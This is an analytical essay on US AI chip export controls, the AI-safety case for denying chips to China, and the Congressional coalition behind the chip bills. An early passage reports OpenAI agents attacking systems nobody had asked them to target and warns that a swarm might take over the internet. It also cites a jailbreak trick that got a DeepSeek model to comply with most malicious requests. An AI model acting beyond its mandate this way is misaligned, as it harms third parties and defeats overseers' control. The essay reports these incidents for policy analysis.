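Chip denial might reduce risk even if nobody pauses, because it limits how many developers can build the most powerful models. After R1 came out, Amodei told ChinaTalk that three to five American companies and now one Chinese company could work at or near the frontier, and that the Chinese company's place depended on how many chips it could get. In Anthropic's preferred future for 2028, a small number of labs lead, all of them American. *Export Controls Are AI Safety*, a Silicon Ranch newsletter post, argues more directly that the spread of powerful AI increases the risk to human survival and that export controls limit the spread.

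How much denying chips to China reduces the risk of an AI catastrophe depends on how careful the excluded developer is. Suppose each of five American labs has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe, independently of the others. The chance that at least one of them causes one is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23%. Adding an equally careful sixth lab raises the total to 26%, and adding one with a 15% chance raises it to 34%. These numbers are invented, but with any similar numbers, most of the danger comes from the labs that keep their chips.

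Anthropic's evidence that Chinese labs are less careful is reasonable but limited. Only 3 of 13 top Chinese labs had published any safety test results as of 2025. In an American government test, a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting around safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. This shows that the model was easier to misuse, but not that it was harder to control. The incident that Amodei found most alarming in 2026 happened at an American company. A swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, including those of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. He added that milder incidents had occurred at other companies, including Anthropic.

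The argument also counts against Anthropic, whose founding added another frontier developer. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, answers that a careful company makes the others more careful, because they copy the practices that help it recruit staff and win customers. He calls this the Race to the Top, and admits that a company at the front has more influence but also speeds up the whole field. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate". On that view, raising other companies to those standards does not justify speeding up the field.

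Zilan Qian argued that Americans shouldn't call export controls "AI safety" because doing so damages the cause of safety in China. Replying to Qian, Silicon Ranch concedes much of this. Even a Chinese researcher who agrees that powerful AI would be safer in fewer hands has no particular reason to agree that those hands should be American. Silicon Ranch therefore suggests restricting chip sales but letting Chinese companies rent computing power abroad, with checks for dangerous uses. Anthropic had asked for the opposite on renting, and the November 2026 rule on remote access moved American policy closer to Anthropic's position.

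In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepts that America can't simply stop while China continues, but thinks Amodei asserts the danger of a Chinese lead more than he demonstrates it. Bauschard also asks why we should assume that the United States will still control AI if it becomes powerful enough to outweigh industry, energy and alliances.

### Slowing down at home

Until September 2026, Anthropic asked for a longer lead but did not propose a rule that would make American labs slow down. Amodei explained in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that he had thought a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because researchers could not learn much about the dangers from the weak models of the time. By 2026 he thought they could learn a great deal. He had already signed the July open letter from AI company employees, which Mowshowitz covered in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*. He now feared that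 in 6 to 12 months a swarm like OpenAI's might be able to take over the internet with a network of hijacked computers.

His plan had three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators access much like an employee's. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of development, with government help because some kinds of cooperation are legally difficult. Finally, democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, especially China.

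The lead-time argument needs the middle step because the American lead over China belongs to several competing companies. If one of them stops for nine months, the others overtake it long before any Chinese lab does, so no company can use the national lead alone. In Part 2 Amodei proposed a law that would, among other things, stop companies from using a much more capable model to help develop the next one for 60 to 90 days. The Texas training run described earlier would have to follow this law, and someone worried only about China would dislike that.

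In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Lifland (2026), of the forecasting group AI Futures Project, modeled a wait of 60 to 90 days starting in January 2027. The median result was a delay of about two months before AI fully automates AI research, and 3.5 to 5 months before it can do nearly all office work. Those delays would fit inside a lead of six to nine months. So the slowdown Amodei has proposed doesn't seem to need tighter chip controls, but the extra year or two he hopes for would need either a much longer lead or an agreement with China.

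Lifland thinks even two years would be too short. Making the risk very small would take many years, longer than any lead the United States could realistically have, so Lifland wants the country to pause AI research as soon as possible and try hard to negotiate a joint slowdown. It would resume research only if that failed, going as slowly as it could without losing to China while also trying to slow China down. Lifland would therefore use chip controls as a fallback, while Amodei would keep them throughout.

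That difference matters most for the last step of Amodei's plan. The September essay also asked Washington to "not sell powerful AI chips or semiconductor manufacturing equipment to China" (Stan, 2026, *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*). Amodei expected such measures to widen the American lead significantly over the next three to five years. A spokesperson for China's Foreign Ministry answered that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global governance of AI. In People's Daily's *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (2026), the technology commentator Xiang Ligang called it contradictory to seek China's cooperation while restricting its chips and trying to pull further ahead. That report came from the state-run Global Times, but Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute raised the same doubt,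 asking what cooperation on safety would look like if China can't have the computing power.

Anthropic answers that a large lead gives America leverage to get Beijing to negotiate. This is plausible, but leverage only works if its holder is willing to trade it. Khan was willing to give up controls as part of a bargain. Amodei wants to pursue coordination while "holding the line on export controls", which leaves unclear what China would get. Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, argues that Beijing won't accept a deal that puts it permanently in second place, and that Washington should use the threat of "throttling" to bargain for a mutual one.

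Chip denial doesn't rule out all cooperation. When President Xi visited Washington in September 2026, the two governments agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, although strict controls were in force. But both governments would give up far more by limiting training than by setting up a hotline. In December, Amodei said he would support a pause if it came with a verifiable global freeze that included China (Betz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO backs AI pause on one condition*). If both sides could verify such a freeze, the size of the lead would matter much less, and the case for denying China chips would be much weaker.

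### The commercial interest

Critics in China and the United States point out that Anthropic would profit from the policies it recommends. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told the Global Times that Anthropic faces growing competition from Chinese open models and wants to protect its advantage. Liu Shaoshan, a researcher in Shenzhen who once worked with Amodei, said that a company gains policy importance and a higher valuation when people see its product as decisive for national security. The American investor Chamath Palihapitiya accused Amodei of trying to stop open models and concentrate power in Anthropic. *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) argues that the conflict extends to the big American labs, which are warning of risk just as cheaper Chinese models reduce their commercial advantage.

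The timing of Anthropic's share sale did not help its case. The company filed a draft for a public offering in June 2026. Around the same time, Amodei published *Policy on the AI Exponential*, an essay The Decoder described as "Cold War logic in AI clothing". In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agreed with Amodei about the dangers of commercial competition but noted that he was not worried enough to delay the share sale, which went ahead in November.

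Amodei replies that Anthropic has given up revenue or part of its commercial lead "at many points" for the sake of its mission. Some of this is easy to verify. Since September 2025 Anthropic has refused to serve companies anywhere in the world that are majority-owned by entities based in China, and it was the only frontier company to do so at the time. It has also opposed the interests of Nvidia, which supplies it with chips and agreed in November 2025 to invest up to $10 billion in the company. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic has sometimes done the right thing at a cost to itself and sometimes has not.

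Anthropic's support for chip denial is weak evidence of its motives. Anthropic doesn't sell chips and had already given up its Chinese customers, so it loses little business under the policy, which handicaps its cheapest rivals. A company that cared only about money or only about safety would support it. OpenAI faces the same Chinese competitors, yet it remained in the trade association that lobbied against the three bills. If only commercial interest mattered, both companies would be expected to fight for chip denial, although members of an association don't necessarily agree with all its letters.

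The limits that Anthropic has accepted on its own work are better evidence. It let in outside evaluators, adopted a 14-day version of the waiting period as an experiment, and delayed a large training run by six weeks. Lifland estimates that the 14-day wait, if kept up, would delay full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and that the postponed run would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days. So far, these limits have set Anthropic back, but only slightly.

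Anthropic's commercial interest is a better reason to check its facts than to dismiss its argument. Its head of national security policy supplied the estimate that America leads by six to nine months, the claim that the lead would be another six to nine months longer without distillation, and the count of millions of closed accounts. Outsiders can test the first estimate by comparing published models, but they can't see the accounts or know how the last two years would have gone without distillation.

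## Chip sales to China since 2025 and the alliance in Congress

While Anthropic was asking Washington for tighter chip controls, the Trump administration was loosening them. During 2025 the United States announced a licensing rule for chip sales almost everywhere, restricted a weaker chip that Nvidia sold in China, dropped the licensing rule, lifted the restriction on the weaker chip, and then approved sales of a stronger one. The officials involved defended these decisions as ways to keep America ahead of China. Safety advocates who had based their case on rivalry with China now had to argue about which policy would win it, a question on which they have no special expertise.

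### The diffusion rule and its withdrawal

The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule on January 15, 2025, five days before it left office. According to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the rule gave countries allocations of computing power and controlled exports of the unpublished weights of certain advanced models. The law firm Steptoe's *Trump Administration Charts New Path on AI Export Controls* describes these as the first export controls on model weights.

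The newsletter Programmable Mutter described the system, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting. Close allies could buy chips almost freely, while China and other adversaries remained almost shut out. Most other countries got a national cap, which companies based there could get around by meeting American security and human rights standards. A large American cloud company could get a single approval for its data centers abroad if it kept at least half of its computing power in the United States, at most a quarter outside the country and its closest allies, and at most 7% in any one capped country. A company with a million chips could therefore put up to 250,000 in capped countries, spread over at least four of them.

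The aim was for the United States and its allies always to have more computing power than everyone else. Programmable Mutter listed five bets the plan depended on. More computing power had to keep producing better AI, and AGI had to be close enough for a short lead to become a lasting one. Officials had to be able to enforce the controls, BIS had to run a worldwide scheme with too few people and poor data, and the next administration had to support the plan. To illustrate the bet on AGI, the newsletter quoted Amodei and Pottinger's article from that month. It described AGI as a long way off and the plan as unlikely to work.

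The diffusion rule came closer to the safety rationale than the October 2022 rules had. BIS wrote of "the unchecked proliferation of the most advanced AI models and largest clusters", a concern about the technology as well as about China. Data centers that wanted the higher caps had to vet their staff and suppliers and meet a strict federal standard for cloud security, which would have made model weights harder to steal. But the rule did not limit what an American company could train in the United States. The Texas training run could have gone ahead, and the developer would have needed a license only to send the weights abroad.

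The Trump administration announced on May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, that it would withdraw the rule and not enforce it. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gives two reasons: the rule would have "stifled American innovation" and offended dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier. The same day, BIS warned companies about using Huawei's AI chips and about letting others train Chinese models on American ones. It promised that these steps would "maintain global AI dominance", roughly the same goal the Biden officials had. The administration dropped the control on model weights and the security standards along with the caps.

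### Selling to China in order to beat China

In April 2025 the administration restricted sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had weakened to comply with American limits on exports to China. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, said there was "bipartisan and broad concern" about what could happen to such chips inside China. Within months the White House reversed the restriction, and in December it approved sales of the more powerful H200, as AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) recounts. Jake Sullivan, Biden's former national security adviser, told the New York Times that the decision was "nuts".

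The approval limited sales to China to half of American sales and required sellers to check that buyers were not military. The government also collected 25% of the price as an import fee, which some commentators consider an illegal charge for a license.

David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, made the best-known argument for selling, which is that the United States wins when the world, China included, runs on American chips. Krishnan summed it up as "Winning the AI race = market share." On this view, developers who buy Nvidia's chips write software for them and tend to keep buying them, and each sale is one that Huawei doesn't make. If Washington refuses to sell, customers will turn to Huawei, which will use the money to improve its chips and may bundle them with Chinese models. Sacks warned that China was already exporting Huawei chips and DeepSeek models to poorer countries,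 and that unless American AI was as easy to buy, "we will forfeit this technology race in large parts of the world".

Part of this argument appeared earlier in Khan and Flynn's 2020 paper and in the Treasury's objections to the October 2022 rules. The America First Policy Institute's *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China* adds that American chip companies hold 50.4% of the world market and make about three-quarters of their sales abroad. But exporting to the world is a different policy from exporting to China. In a September 2026 op-ed listed on its *AI and Emerging Technology* page, the institute complained that powerful chips were "moving into China again" and called for a trade agenda that would maintain the American lead.

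The AI Frontiers commentary disputes the idea that chip sales produce lasting loyalty. Supporters of exports often cite Huawei's success in selling 5G phone networks, but a country that buys Huawei's 5G equipment must also use its software, whereas a buyer of Nvidia chips can run any model on them. Of 103 models that Chinese developers made in 2024, 100 were trained on American hardware. Dean Ball, the main staff author of Trump's executive order on AI exports, has admitted that America could end up subsidizing foreign data centers that run Chinese AI.

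Huawei also had little to export. The commentary put its 2025 production at about 805,000 AI chips, far below China's own demand, and Huawei's published plans did not have it matching the H200 before late 2027. If those figures are right, Sacks was worrying about a competitor that could not yet supply its home market. His argument is stronger as a warning about the 2030s, when a protected Huawei might be able to sell to everyone. Anthropic's Chhabra conceded that the controls would probably stop working in that same period.

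The AI Frontiers commentary proposes that American companies rent out chips in data centers in the United States or close allies instead of selling them. The provider could then check who its customers were and notice an unusually large training run, which a seller can't do once the chips leave the country. This proposal serves the safety rationale better than either a ban or a sale, because the provider could spot a dangerous training run by any customer. But the commentary applies it to foreign customers and presents it as a way for America to earn more money and keep more control.

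The Trump administration never had to choose firmly between denying chips and selling them. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed exporting the "full AI technology stack" to other countries and denying adversaries advanced computing power. Some AI safety advocates gave many of the plan's recommendations qualified support, according to the online forum Just Security. Because the plan contained both policies, advocates could easily support part of it, but they had little say over which part officials carried out. In December 2025 the administration approved sales of the H200 chip to China.

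### If superintelligence is far away

Brookings' *If superintelligence isn't imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) bases its position on how close superintelligence is. It takes this question from a *Foreign Affairs* article by Sullivan and Tal Feldman, who argued that if superintelligence is achievable and China is racing toward it, Washington should tighten controls on every layer of the chip supply chain. Brookings accepts that a blockade might make sense if superintelligence were a few years away and needed chips that only America had, because the first country to build it would gain a permanent advantage. But if AI is a normal product that improves gradually, Brookings argues, a blockade shuts American companies out of their largest foreign market and hands it to Chinese chipmakers.

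In February 2026 Brookings argued that the second description was right, because larger models were bringing only modest gains and leading models had become hard to tell apart. Those conditions did not last, given the acceleration that Amodei described in September. So the Brookings argument now supports tight controls, at least for readers who accept its reasoning about what superintelligence would mean.

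Even if superintelligence is close, chip controls help only if they work. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that smugglers get around them, that better algorithms reduce the need for chips, and that a country's gains depend partly on how widely it uses AI. The objection about algorithms is weaker than it looks, because a developer with more chips can use the better algorithms too. But smuggling does happen, and Chinese labs' success with fewer chips shows that the controls slow them down without stopping them.

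Brookings and Sullivan disagree about when superintelligence will arrive but agree about nearly everything else. Both assume that the point of reaching it first is to have an advantage over China. Someone who fears losing control of AI would also change their mind about policy if superintelligence were close, but would mostly want American labs to slow down. That recommendation doesn't follow from the national-security framing, whenever superintelligence arrives.

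### The chip bills

Congress moved in the opposite direction from the White House. Its first attempt was the GAIN AI Act of 2025, which would have required chipmakers to offer advanced chips to American buyers before exporting them to China and other "countries of concern". Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, championed it. Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support, and negotiators removed it from the defense authorization act for fiscal 2026. Congress passes that act every year to set defense policy, which makes it a good way to pass bills that might fail alone.

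The limit on chips failed, but the final act included the FIGHT China Act, which restricts American investment in sensitive Chinese technology. The investment limit was the China hawks' lasting gain that year. The Senate passed the package 77 to 20 in December 2025 and Trump signed it the next day, according to the Senate Banking Committee's *Scott Highlights Banking Wins in FY26 NDAA, Condemns CCP Influence* (2025).

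The GAIN AI Act is awkward for safety advocates to support. If American labs get the first chance to buy every advanced chip, they can train larger models sooner, and only Chinese buyers lose. An advocate who believes a longer American lead makes AI safer could still favor the bill, but one who worries about the Texas training run would, by supporting the bill, be helping to supply that run with chips.

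In July 2026 senators put three other bills into a proposed amendment to their defense bill for fiscal 2027. Office of Senator Jim Banks' *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item on the senator's website, called this "a big win for China hawks". The House Foreign Affairs Committee had already advanced versions of all three with support from both parties. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes the versions that negotiators had reached by December:

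- The AI OVERWATCH Act would ban sales of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, one generation ahead of the H200, to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months. It would give Congress 30 days to block licenses for other advanced chips, and it would also restrict Chinese companies' remote use of chips in foreign data centers.
- The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips shipped abroad.
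- The MATCH Act would restrict sales and servicing of chipmaking machines from companies such as ASML and Tokyo Electron, and give partner governments 150 days to align their own controls.

The MATCH Act is close to what Khan and Flynn proposed in 2020, though it relies more on pressuring allies than on getting their agreement. An earlier version would have banned ASML from servicing restricted machines in China, but negotiators softened it so that ASML would need American permission instead.

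Negotiators also cut the Blackwell ban from two years to 18 months. If Trump signed the bill in December 2026, the ban would last until about June 2028 instead of the end of that year. If the decisive models arrive by 2028, as Anthropic expects, the ban could end in the middle of the period it is supposed to cover. The power to block licenses might not make up for that, because it resembles the procedure Congress can use to object to large arms sales, which has never stopped a sale.

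### Who backed the bills, and why

Three conservative groups, American Compass, the Foundation for American Innovation and Heritage Action, wrote to House leaders in August to ask for all three bills. Their letter called dominance in AI chips "a national and economic security imperative" for the United States and its allies (Chalfant 2026, *Right-leaning US groups push chip curbs*). Senator Tom Cotton, the Arkansas Republican who introduced the Chip Security Act in the Senate, talked about smuggling, remote access and "Communist China". Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat who backs all three bills, said at a hearing that the United States shouldn't send China chips or the machines to make them.

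Safety advocates wanted the same bills to pass. Anthropic left its trade association in September over lobbying against chip bills it supported, citing both the fear of a stronger Chinese Communist Party and the lead-time argument. Americans for Responsible Innovation, a Washington group that also campaigns for safeguards on American AI, has pushed for chip controls since 2025. The Alliance for Secure AI, a nonprofit, has followed the bills closely. Its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, told Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that there was as much as a 65% chance that at least a couple of the measures would pass. The published interview covers votes and deals but not AI risk.

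It is unclear how much of this was an organized alliance. The groups supported the same bills, and some of them probably talked to each other, but Banks and Warren had their own reasons for backing the bills. The Senate Banking Committee called one of its hearings *Protecting America's AI Advantage*, a title nearly any hawk could support. On the chip bills, the safety groups joined an existing coalition.

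The White House, the technology industry and Beijing all opposed the bills. In July, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026) quoted a Chinese embassy spokesperson who warned of "arbitrary disruption and damage" to supply chains and told Washington to stop "weaponising" trade and technology. This gives some support to the escalation objection, but the spokesperson was complaining about the bills themselves. Beijing would presumably have complained just as much if the bills' sponsors had talked only about AI safety.

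### What the Nvidia scandal changed

Before November 2026, the bills had support in both parties, but their passage was in doubt. In July, Senate Democrats had voted against starting debate on the defense bill because of its cost and the war with Iran. The Information's *Nvidia's Next Headache* reports that in late October White House officials gave congressional staff their views on the export measures, so negotiations were already going on.

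On November 12 Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after admitting to an affair. *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify* (Mollenkamp, 2026) cites news reports that the woman was an executive at Megaspeed, a Singaporean customer of Nvidia, and that the US government believed she had spied for China. Beijing denies that she is a spy. The US government also suspects Megaspeed of helping China get restricted chips. Huang had been one of the strongest opponents of export controls, and John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, asked whether Chinese intelligence had influenced his views.

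The scandal changed what congressional leaders would say in public. On the day Huang resigned, House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters there was "a developing consensus in Congress" for limiting chip exports to China, according to Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026). Reuters also found Chinese AI companies hurrying to rent Nvidia computing power abroad because they expected Washington to restrict it. A week later, BIS issued its rule on remote access. By November 24, Talking Points Memo's *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls* was reporting that a tighter export bill might get enough votes to override a veto.

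Trump, by contrast, vouched for Huang, and the board reinstated him after 11 days. Nash (2026) reports in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* that this increased demand in both parties for tougher limits, as did documents showing the administration had approved very large chip sales to Chinese companies. Meanwhile, the Commerce Department restricted seven Asian firms.

On December 3 Huang testified to the Senate Banking Committee that he believed smugglers were getting computers with Nvidia chips into China, but he maintained that the company had obeyed export law (Mollman and Feldman 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*). Shortly before the hearing, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, agreed to attach the three bills to the defense package. Politico described this as Scott's first signal of support, as quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*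 (2026). Faisal writes that Scott was the last lawmaker whose approval the negotiators needed.

As of December 5, both chambers still had to pass the final package and Trump still had to sign it before the bills became law. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution told Marketplace that Trump would have to sign because he wants the military spending. Steinhauser expected a bargain in which Huang stays at Nvidia and Congress gets more control over chips.

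The scandal won the bills new votes but added little to their text. All three were in the Senate amendment by July, and their main provisions come from the previous two years. The remaining leaders were persuaded by a story about espionage, in which Chinese agents might influence an American company. In securitization theory's terms, the audience accepted a threat that the safety advocates had not described. The advocates' long support may have helped keep the bills ready for such a moment, but Banks, Warren and Cotton would probably have done so anyway.

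### Would any of it restrict American AI?

The table applies the Texas test from earlier to each measure since 2025.

| Measure | Position on December 5, 2026 | Effect on a large training run in Texas |
|---|---|---|
| Diffusion rule | Withdrawn in May 2025 | None, though exporting the finished weights could need a license |
| GAIN AI Act | Removed from the fiscal 2026 defense act | Would make it easier, by giving American buyers first call on chips |
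| FIGHT China Act | Law since December 2025 | None |
| BIS rule on remote access | In force since November 19, 2026 | None, unless the data center significantly serves a Chinese-headquartered company |
| AI OVERWATCH Act | Attached to the fiscal 2027 defense package | None for an American developer |
| MATCH Act | Attached to the same package | None |
| Chip Security Act | Attached to the same package | None, because it covers chips shipped abroad |

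The measures in the table are export controls, so none would stop an American company from training a dangerous model at home. Safety advocates could reply that slowing Chinese labs also reduces risk, and that they seek limits on American labs through other bills. But even if the chip bills pass, advocates can't count them as safety rules for American AI.

### Location checks as a test

The location checks in the Chip Security Act could serve both AI safety and national security. In a common proposal for such checks, a server at a known place sends the chip a random number. The chip signs the number with a built-in secret key and sends it back, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Because the signal can't travel faster than light, the reply time limits how far away the chip can be.

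Light covers about 300 kilometers in a millisecond, and no signal is faster. Suppose a server in Singapore gets a correctly signed reply from a chip after 10 milliseconds. The signal has traveled at most 3,000 kilometers there and back, so the chip must be within 1,500 kilometers of Singapore. A chip in Kuala Lumpur, about 300 kilometers away, can easily reply in that time, but one in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometers away, needs at least about 25 milliseconds. The check doesn't depend on the owner's honesty, but it fails if someone extracts the chip's key and puts it in another machine near the server.

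The technique shows where a chip is, but not who is using it or what for. If a Chinese company rents chips in Malaysia, as ByteDance and Alibaba have done, the chips are still at the location listed in their paperwork. The hawks therefore also wanted limits on remote access.

Smuggling matters both to safety advocates, who want to know about large clusters wherever they are, and to hawks, who want to know about the ones in China. Estimates of the number of American AI chips smuggled into China in 2024 range from tens of thousands to hundreds of thousands. The upper end would be enough for the 100,000-chip training run used as an example earlier, if someone could gather the chips in one place. Barnett's plan and the chip register that Hendrycks and colleagues proposed would both need location checks even if China were not a competitor.

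As written, the act serves only the hawk's purpose. Warren summarized it by saying that "any chip that leaves the United States should be tagged" to show which country it goes to. Chips that stay in the United States would not need a tag, although American cloud companies own most of the world's AI compute. Nvidia made the same distinction in late November, when it said it would require companies outside the United States that rent out its chips to adopt its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track processors for American government audits.

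To turn the Chip Security Act into a safety measure, Congress would first have to extend its checks to chips in the United States. It would also need to know what the chips were being used for, since the same cluster can serve millions of customers or train one dangerous model. Data center operators might have to report any training run above a compute threshold, as Biden's 2023 order required of developers. Chatham House proposes compute thresholds and checks on cloud customers along with chip controls, but largely as further barriers against adversaries. Expanding the act into a domestic register would be fairly easy technically, because the same chips could carry the same keys, but much harder politically, because the government would be inspecting American companies.

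Location checks could also help with an agreement between Washington and Beijing, since each would want to know where the other's big clusters were. But a Chinese negotiator may be reluctant to rely on a tracker that Congress mandated to keep chips out of China. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain alleged tracking and remote-shutdown risks in the H20. Inspectors from both countries would probably need to examine the tracker's design or build a new one together.

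Location checks give some support to the advocates who argue from rivalry with China. Congress may pay for a tool that a later safety law could use, and fear of losing control of AI would not have persuaded it to do so this year. But the tool will help with safety only if Congress later votes to apply it in the United States.

### "America First" and the choice of allies

The conservative group Humans First has tried to win those votes on the right. In May 2026 it organized a letter from more than 60 people affiliated with Trump, including his former adviser Steve Bannon, asking the White House to require a review of the most powerful AI models before release. The Washington Examiner's *Conservative group urges Trump to test most powerful AI models* quotes its complaint about "unelected elites" experimenting on the public "without safeguards or accountability". Google, Microsoft and xAI had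 just agreed to give the government early access to their models, but only voluntarily.

This is also a national appeal, but the threat to the American people comes from American companies. It does not clearly fit Sears's contrast between protecting humanity and protecting the nation from a rival, or the table of rationales at the start of this history. But it passes the Texas test, because the company in Texas would have to submit its model for review.

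In October Humans First published an "America First AI Policy" platform. *Conservative AI safety group proposes export controls, visa restrictions* (Gold, 2026) describes the group as advocating stronger guardrails. The platform shows what a broader alliance can involve, because it combines export controls, which the hawks and Anthropic also support, with visa restrictions, which belong to a separate argument about immigration. Many people in AI safety would find the visa restrictions hard to accept, since AI research in the United States depends heavily on people born abroad. The restrictions might slow American labs a little, but they might also send researchers to labs in other countries, including China.

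Advocates who favor such alliances can point out that a bill Trump opposes needs two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto, so it needs many Republicans. If only the left wants rules for AI, the rules will fail whenever the right controls any part of the government. *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project* (Baeza Garcia, 2026) reports that Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, launched the project in July to win over conservatives. The need for Republican votes is presumably part of the reason.

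Zilan Qian complains that calling export controls "AI safety" damages the cause of AI safety in China. A similar objection applies to the alliance in Congress. A senator who hears about AI danger mainly in hearings on chip smuggling may conclude that the danger ends once the smuggling does. Advocates also have to decide whether to defend the rest of an ally's platform, criticize it and risk the alliance, or keep quiet.

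Much depends on whether support for chip controls carries over to rules for American companies. Humans First is some evidence that it can, since it asked for a review of American models before publishing its platform on export controls. The three conservative groups that wrote to House leaders in August seem less likely to support such rules, because their letter was about dominance. Control of Congress changes hands in January 2027, and Warren, who backs all the chip bills, is in line to chair the Banking Committee. If advocates then propose extending location checks to American data centers, Heritage Action and American Compass will have to say whether they support tracking dangerous chips in general or only those on their way to China.

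## The race with China as an argument against AI safety rules

Like safety advocates, companies and investors who oppose safety rules for American AI argue from rivalry with China. They say that a rule that slows an American developer helps a Chinese one. Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026) describes two camps whose policies conflict directly. One thinks AI is dangerous and wants to slow it down through global cooperation. The other thinks AI is a race between nations and wants to speed it up while handicapping China. An advocate who borrows the second camp's language to win chip controls may weaken the case for safety rules at home. This is the displacement objection, which holds that arguing from rivalry with China moves attention and policy away from reducing AI risk.

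The objection is a causal claim, so examples of companies using the China argument aren't enough to establish it. It also requires a reason to think that safety advocates made that argument stronger, or that they would have achieved more without using it.

### From Facebook to SB 1047

American companies used the argument early. In 2017 China's State Council published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. That year, according to the New Yorker, Sam Altman of OpenAI told American intelligence officials that China had an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government funding to keep up. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg, under pressure over Facebook's handling of users' data, told senators that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. Transformer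 recounts both episodes. Zuckerberg's is the clearer example of a company using China to argue against regulation, because Altman was asking for money and was arguably a safety advocate at the time, when OpenAI was a nonprofit founded to develop AI safely.

AI companies briefly sounded friendlier to rules after ChatGPT's release, and spent 2023 insisting that they were "pro-regulation", according to AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*. But the China argument already appeared in the Senate hearings of 2023 and 2024. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a thematic analysis of those hearings, finds that industry witnesses tied American values to unrestricted AI development and that a number of senators then made the same connection. The witnesses may not have persuaded them, since the senators may already have held that view. Senator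 Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, spoke of the "American way of putting things in place" as a way to regulate.

The first big fight was over California's SB 1047 in 2024. The bill would have required developers to test models trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a cost of over $100 million, for severe dangers before release. It could have covered the Texas training run if the developer did business in California. The political arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored the bill, and the center's director, Hendrycks, later co-wrote *Superintelligence Strategy*. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz paid for a website, stopsb1047.com, that urged Californians to contact their legislators and warned that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI." The firm's co-founder Marc Andreessen had already written that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance".

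The legislature passed the bill anyway, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. His stated objection, that the bill regulated models by size regardless of how people used them, did not concern China. The campaign may still have influenced him, but the veto is poor evidence that the China argument worked, especially since a governor of California had plenty of other reasons to worry about the state's AI companies.

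### The 2025 AI Action Plan

In January 2025, President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI the same day DeepSeek released R1. David Sacks said R1 proved Trump right, because the order had "hamstrung" American companies without regard to whether China would do the same. "Hamstrung" is a strong word for an order that mainly required developers to submit reports.

At a summit in Paris, Vice President JD Vance warned that excessive regulation could kill the AI industry "just as it's taking off". When the White House asked for ideas for an AI plan, OpenAI's submission mentioned China more than 30 times and invoked it in every policy proposal, including faster construction of data centers and looser copyright rules for training data. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) notes that the submission also warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Anthropic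 sells similar products, but its submission cited the rivalry to ask for tighter chip controls and government tests of new models.

The AI Action Plan, published in July, opened by declaring that the United States was in a race for global dominance in AI. Foreign Affairs' *The Myth of the AI Race* says the plan treated AI as a contest with "a single finish line and a single victor". The plan called for removing regulatory barriers, building infrastructure faster, discouraging state AI rules and buying more AI for the government, especially for the Pentagon. It also called for research into understanding and controlling AI systems, which safety advocates had wanted for years. The plan's focus on the race crowded out binding rules but left room for safety research, which can make American products better.

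Its effect abroad is easier to see. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, was at a conference in Shanghai when the plan came out. A Chinese participant told the group that its first line made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails. This is only one remark, but it is the kind of evidence that would support the escalation objection, because the participant was complaining about the plan's wording, whereas Beijing's complaints about the chip bills were about the bills themselves.

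### Campaigns against state laws

Congress had not passed a general AI safety law, so opponents of regulation focused on state laws. In May 2025 the House passed a tax and spending bill with a section that barred states from enforcing AI rules for ten years. Supporters of the section said that a patchwork of state laws stifled innovation and hindered competition with China, according to Poynter (2025). The American Edge Project, a group funded by Meta, ran advertisements about the race with China, and its head warned that uncoordinated state laws would let China "surge ahead."

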